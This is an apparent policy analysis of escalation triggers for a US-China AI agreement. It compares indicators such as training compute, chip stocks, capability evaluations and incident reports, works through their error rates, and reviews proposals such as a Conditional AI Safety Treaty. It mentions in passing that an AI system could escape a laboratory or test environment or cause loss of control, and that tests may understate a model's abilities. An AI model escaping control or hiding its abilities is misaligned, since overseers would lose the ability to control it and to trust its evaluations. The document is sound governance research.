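| Indicator | Dispute | Kind | Could more data settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations a company's chips performed | Measurement | Mostly, with records that both sides trust |
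| Training compute | Whether a distilled model inherits the stronger model's compute | Counting rule | No |
| Chip stocks | How many smuggled or undeclared chips a state holds | Measurement | Partly, since some chips may stay hidden |
| Chip stocks | Whether a rented chip belongs to its user, its owner or its location | Counting rule | No |
| Capability evaluations | Whether a low score shows a model's real limit | Measurement | Partly, since more testing can raise the estimate but can't prove a limit |
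| Capability evaluations | Which attempts, tools and safeguards a test allows | Counting rule | No |
| Incident reports | Whether a person or an AI system directed an attack, and for whom | Measurement | Often, if developers' logs and other evidence can be shared |
| Incident reports | Whether an attack directed by people counts | Counting rule | No |
| Economic signals | Whether sales through partners count in full | Counting rule | No, but companies can report both figures |
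| Economic signals | Whether AI caused a change in jobs or sales | Meaning | Partly, and usually late |
| All five | Whether a reading shows a genuine threat or only competition | Meaning | Rarely |

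## Whether to rely on one indicator or several

A reluctant government could find something to dispute in each of the five indicators. Negotiators could choose the best one and keep the rule simple, or combine several so that one catches what another misses.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares one quantity, such as training compute, with one value. Rival states have good reason to like such a rule because they have to agree on only one way to measure, and a government that wants to delay stricter rules can dispute only one measurement. The drawback is that a government could cheat by hiding only that quantity.

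*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that some researchers would use other measures alongside training compute, such as the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the training data, or the model's expected abilities. Most of these would add little, because parameter counts tend to rise with training compute, data quality has no standard measure, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It would be more useful to combine different kinds of evidence, such as chip counts, test results and accidents.

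### What a combination does to the errors

Suppose two states use three independent indicators. Each has a 10% chance of firing when there is no danger and a 20% chance of staying silent when there is. If the stricter rules begin when any one indicator fires, the chances of error are:

false trigger = 1 − 0.9^3 = 27.1%

missed trigger = 0.2^3 = 0.8%

If at least two of the three have to fire, they are:

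false trigger = 3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8%

missed trigger = 3 × 0.2^2 × 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4%

The table also includes a rule that requires all three. The fourth column applies if the danger is present in one review out of ten, and the last column applies if one party has suppressed one indicator.

| Rule | False triggers | Missed triggers | Share of alarms that are real | Missed triggers with one indicator suppressed |
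|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single indicator | 10% | 20% | 47% | 100% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 29% | 4% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 78% | 36% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 98% | 100% |

Requiring two of three indicators to fire gives fewer errors of both kinds than relying on one, as long as nobody interferes. If a government suppresses one of the three, for instance by refusing to let testers examine its models, the other two must both fire. The chance of that is only 64%, so the parties miss 36% of dangers, more than they would with a single indicator that nobody suppressed. Requiring all three is even worse, because a government can block the stricter rules by suppressing any one of them.

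The parties could treat a suppressed indicator as if it had fired. Only one of the other two would then have to fire, and missed triggers would fall to 4%. False triggers would rise to 19%, which gives a government with nothing to hide a reason to let the testers in. But the parties would need an exception for accidental failures, such as a broken sensor, and they could argue about which failures were accidental.

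### Why compute and chip stocks are not independent

These figures hold only if the indicators fail for unrelated reasons, but training compute and chip stocks often fail together. When better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, the developer also needs fewer chips, so both indicators can miss the model. Smuggled chips make a state's chip stock look smaller than it is, so outsiders who use that stock to calculate an upper limit on the state's training compute also set the limit too low.

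In the extreme case, the compute and chip indicators are always right or wrong together. If the third indicator is a capability test, it then can't change the result of a two-of-three rule, because the other two always agree. The error rates return to 10% and 20%, the same as for a single indicator. The real overlap is smaller, so adding chips to compute would reduce errors somewhat, but less than the table suggests.

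Chip stocks, capability evaluations and incident reports would make a better set, because they rely on different evidence. They still aren't fully independent, because a government that runs a secret project on undeclared chips can hide the chips, the model and any laboratory accidents.

### Starting with consultation and ending with limits

Negotiators can use different rules for different obligations. An early and visible indicator, such as the size of a state's chip stockpile, could trigger only consultation or testing, while limits on development would require a more specific one, such as a test showing that a model can attack a power grid.

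But a staged design can miss dangers at either stage. If testers examine only the models that cross a compute threshold, they will miss any dangerous model below it. With the error rates from the example, the two stages together would miss 36% of dangers. The parties can reduce this by making the early trigger very sensitive, though this means a lot of unnecessary testing. Suppose the trigger misses only 2% of dangers but fires for half of all harmless models. If the later test is as accurate as before, the two stages together miss about 22% of dangers, and only 5% of harmless models face limits.

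Staging also saves time. The two governments could use the consultation to agree on test conditions, get testers into place and draft the orders to companies. Their procedures might take 120 days, and much of that time would then have passed before a test found anything.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The fullest proposal of this kind began with Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an essay by a nonprofit that appeared in *Time* in 2024. It built on a call for if-then commitments by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, and wanted at least the United States and China to sign. Scholefield and colleagues worked out the provisions the following year. They give the main role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models:

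1. The institutes set a threshold for training compute and revise it as methods improve. They may add other measures.
2. Public evaluators test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings.
3. Auditors check how well the developer protects the model against theft and manages risks.
4. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse.
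5. If they find that it does, the states must make sure that its development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Several other proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models too dangerous for companies to develop, but Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception.

The institutes therefore choose which models to examine based on compute, and use their own judgement to decide which ones must stop. This fits the strengths of both indicators. But the paper doesn't give a figure for the compute threshold or define "unacceptable", so it leaves the two hardest negotiations for later.

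Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make capability evaluations comprehensive and reliable. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Treating failure as a sign of safety assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the test. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with novices, and designing practical tests that approximate it.

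Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that bans the largest training runs from the start, rather than waiting for a trigger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They add that once a dangerous model exists, states have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more invasive measures. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities.

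Existing models pose a serious problem for any agreement that relies on testing finished ones. The conditional treaty reduces this problem by requiring tests during development, but a model could still gain a dangerous ability between tests. States could address the worry about chips and secret sites more simply, by making chip registers and inspections unconditional and attaching the trigger only to the limits.

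The remaining difference is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. Such governments would find a conditional treaty easier to sign.

They also sketch a gradual path to their agreement. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. They would move from one stage to the next when they had the political will, rather than when an indicator reached a set level, so this is not a staged trigger.

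### How capable models are and how fast they improve

A trigger can respond to a level, such as a score of 184 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or to a rate, such as a gain of more than 20 points in a year. Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D automation includes progress at twice its earlier pace. The Institute for Progress mentions speed as one way to decide which AI research to slow down. Its approach could still allow much faster progress than today's, as long as jumps like the one to Claude Mythos didn't happen every day.

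A trigger based on the rate of progress can give warning while models are still well below a dangerous level. But it is never met if they approach that level steadily, and a rate is harder to measure than a level. If each score has a typical error of three points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 4.2 points. Over three months, models gain 3.5 points at the normal pace and 7 at twice that pace, so the parties could easily confuse the two. Over a year the gains are 14 and 28, which are easy to tell apart, but waiting that long uses up the time the warning was meant to provide.

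Different measures can also show different rates of progress. In August, according to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a higher trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up.

A trigger based on the rate of improvement is also unfair to a country that is catching up. If Chinese models start ten points behind American ones and catch up in a year, they might gain 24 points while American models gain 14. A trigger set at 20 points a year would then fire for China, even though its models were no more capable than American ones.

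The parties could combine a level and a rate by estimating how long they have left:

time left = (dangerous level − current best score) ÷ yearly gain

If the dangerous level is 184 and the best score is 174, AI would reach that level in about 260 days at 14 points a year, or about 130 days at twice that pace. If the governments need 120 days for their procedures, they might agree to begin consulting when fewer than 180 days remain. They would then have to begin now at the faster pace, but not yet at the slower one. The main weakness of this estimate is that nobody knows the dangerous level.

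### Lowering a compute trigger

A compute trigger becomes outdated as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold, and the Institute for Progress suggests at least tenfold. To keep covering the same ability, the parties would have to lower the trigger by the same factor each year. The table starts with a trigger of 10^27 FLOP, and its last column shows how long it would take to fall to a level that a site with 10,000 H100s could reach in 100 days. A site of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

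| Yearly improvement | Trigger after one year | Trigger after two years | Time until a site that small could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 years |
| 10 times | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 months |

Lowering the trigger therefore works for only a limited time. *The Closing Window* points out that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

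Some proposals for domestic rules would raise the threshold instead of lowering it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the American figure of 10^26 to rise, so that it continues to cover only a few leading systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to the same figure. Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator with a small staff that wants to examine only the most advanced models, since these use more compute every year. Lowering it makes sense for an escalation trigger, which stands for a particular danger that developers can reach with less compute every year.

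The parties would have to review the number often. Scholefield and colleagues mention one draft treaty under which states would meet to do so at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. If methods improve tenfold a year, the trigger could become ten times too high between yearly reviews, but at most about 1.5 times too high between reviews held every two months.

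Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that the parties use test results to lower the compute trigger. If a score that once took 10^27 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^26, the trigger falls to 2 × 10^26. But a distilled model might reach the score with a hundredth of the compute. The trigger would then fall a hundredfold and cover many harmless models, unless the parties left distilled models out of the calculation.

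According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European law has no formula for changing its threshold. Rival states have a greater need for one, because a government that would lose from a lower threshold can refuse to approve it. They could write a yearly reduction into the treaty that takes effect unless both governments agree to cancel it, so neither could block it alone.

### Who declares that a trigger has fired

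The simplest arrangement is for each state to decide for itself whether the trigger has been met. Arms treaties already let states make a similar judgment when they want to leave. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that such clauses cause disputes, and gives the example of North Korea's withdrawal, which the United Nations doesn't recognise as legitimate. An escalation trigger would instead give states reason to stay silent about events that everyone else could see.

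The conditional treaty could end up close to self-declaration, with the United States in effect relying on China's verdict about Chinese models and China relying on the American verdict about American ones. As Scholefield and colleagues note, a safety institute may be able to examine a model closely only if a developer in its own country built it, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. At the time, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

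A joint technical body would give both governments a say, but its decisions depend on what happens when they disagree. Scher and colleagues use two different defaults. Some permitted training runs need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a disagreement stops the run. A lowered compute threshold lasts more than 30 days only if both governments approve, so a disagreement restores the old one. A body with equal votes can therefore be strict or lenient, depending on whether a tie leads to the stricter or the looser outcome.

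Researchers who study domestic rules face the same choice. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous before they can act. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think that developers should have to prove it safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. When the evidence is unclear, development would continue under Righetti's assumption but stop under Miotti and Wasil's proposal. Given how long the evidence about Anthropic's models remained inconclusive, what happens by default might matter more than which test is chosen.

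An outside panel of experts could break a deadlock between the two governments. Finke considers such a panel for the opposite decision, when to relax limits on AI, and explains why states might reject its verdict. They may weigh the risks differently, such as by caring more about unemployment than about runaway AI, or they may be more or less cautious than the experts. They could also see the panel as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to sign. Narrower questions would help, because a panel could decide whether a model broke out of a test environment without deciding how much risk the world should accept.

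Finke prefers to limit AI for a fixed period and let a new organisation, set up at the start, specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. Negotiators could handle escalation the same way, by creating the organisation now and letting it choose the triggers once it knows more. But by then each government would also know more about which triggers would hurt it.

Finke ranks accuracy above ease of verification because he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He expects less fearful governments to care more about sovereignty and verification. Washington and Beijing in 2026 fit the second description better, so a trigger they can both check is probably more realistic than one that tracks the danger more closely.

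### Parallel triggers

The two countries could also avoid joint decisions. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", under which each country makes its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because this serves its own security. Sheehan considers strong binding agreements unlikely for now and would treat them as a bonus. Dialogue between the two governments would help each learn how well the other understands the risks. He opposes using that dialogue to trade Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession won't produce real safety work.

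Applied to triggers, this approach would let Washington and Beijing each choose an indicator, announce when it had fired and tighten their own rules. They wouldn't need to agree on a common chip count or a panel. Parallel triggers might work well for dangers that threaten the developer's own country first, such as an AI system escaping from a laboratory. They would do less to restrain the race between the two countries, because if the American trigger fired first, American companies would have to slow down while Chinese ones continued, and Washington would be tempted to raise its threshold. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

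The Institute for Progress takes a position between parallel and joint triggers. It recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also start to discuss which verification tools to use and whether to audit each other or use a third party. As a precedent, the Institute cites the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024. Common guidelines could include the same indicators and thresholds without obliging either country to act on them. The countries would gain experience measuring the same things and could make the thresholds binding later.

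The Institute also wants Washington to tighten its chip controls, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. It estimates that tighter controls and other measures might extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. That could make Beijing less willing to help write the guidelines, and it would find a treaty that preserved a two-year lead harder to accept.

Official plans are closer to Sheehan's approach. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The paper mentions no shared trigger.

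### Red lines agreed before a crisis

Governments that won't accept a binding trigger now can still prepare in case they become willing later. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends agreeing on red lines for particular kinds of crisis, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Crossing a red line would activate a protocol that officials had already written, such as one for reporting threats. States could also draft whole agreements in advance. The United States led work on an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries had the political will to adopt it at Kigali in 2016.

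Chatham House thinks states should settle the scope, main obligations and technical language of such a draft in advance if it is to be useful. They should also divide it into parts that they can match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it. They can leave the most contentious questions, such as how much sovereignty to give up, until they decide whether to bring it into force.

A ready-made draft doesn't commit anyone, so governments that doubt the danger may be willing to work on it, but they can also ignore it when the crisis comes. It would probably come into force only after serious harm, although a near miss might be enough to persuade governments to adopt it.

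Part of the response can be automatic even without a treaty. Chatham House suggests that governments adopt domestic emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their activities, under court supervision. If Washington and Beijing both had such powers, they could write the same conditions into their laws, and neither would need a new political decision to act when those conditions arose.
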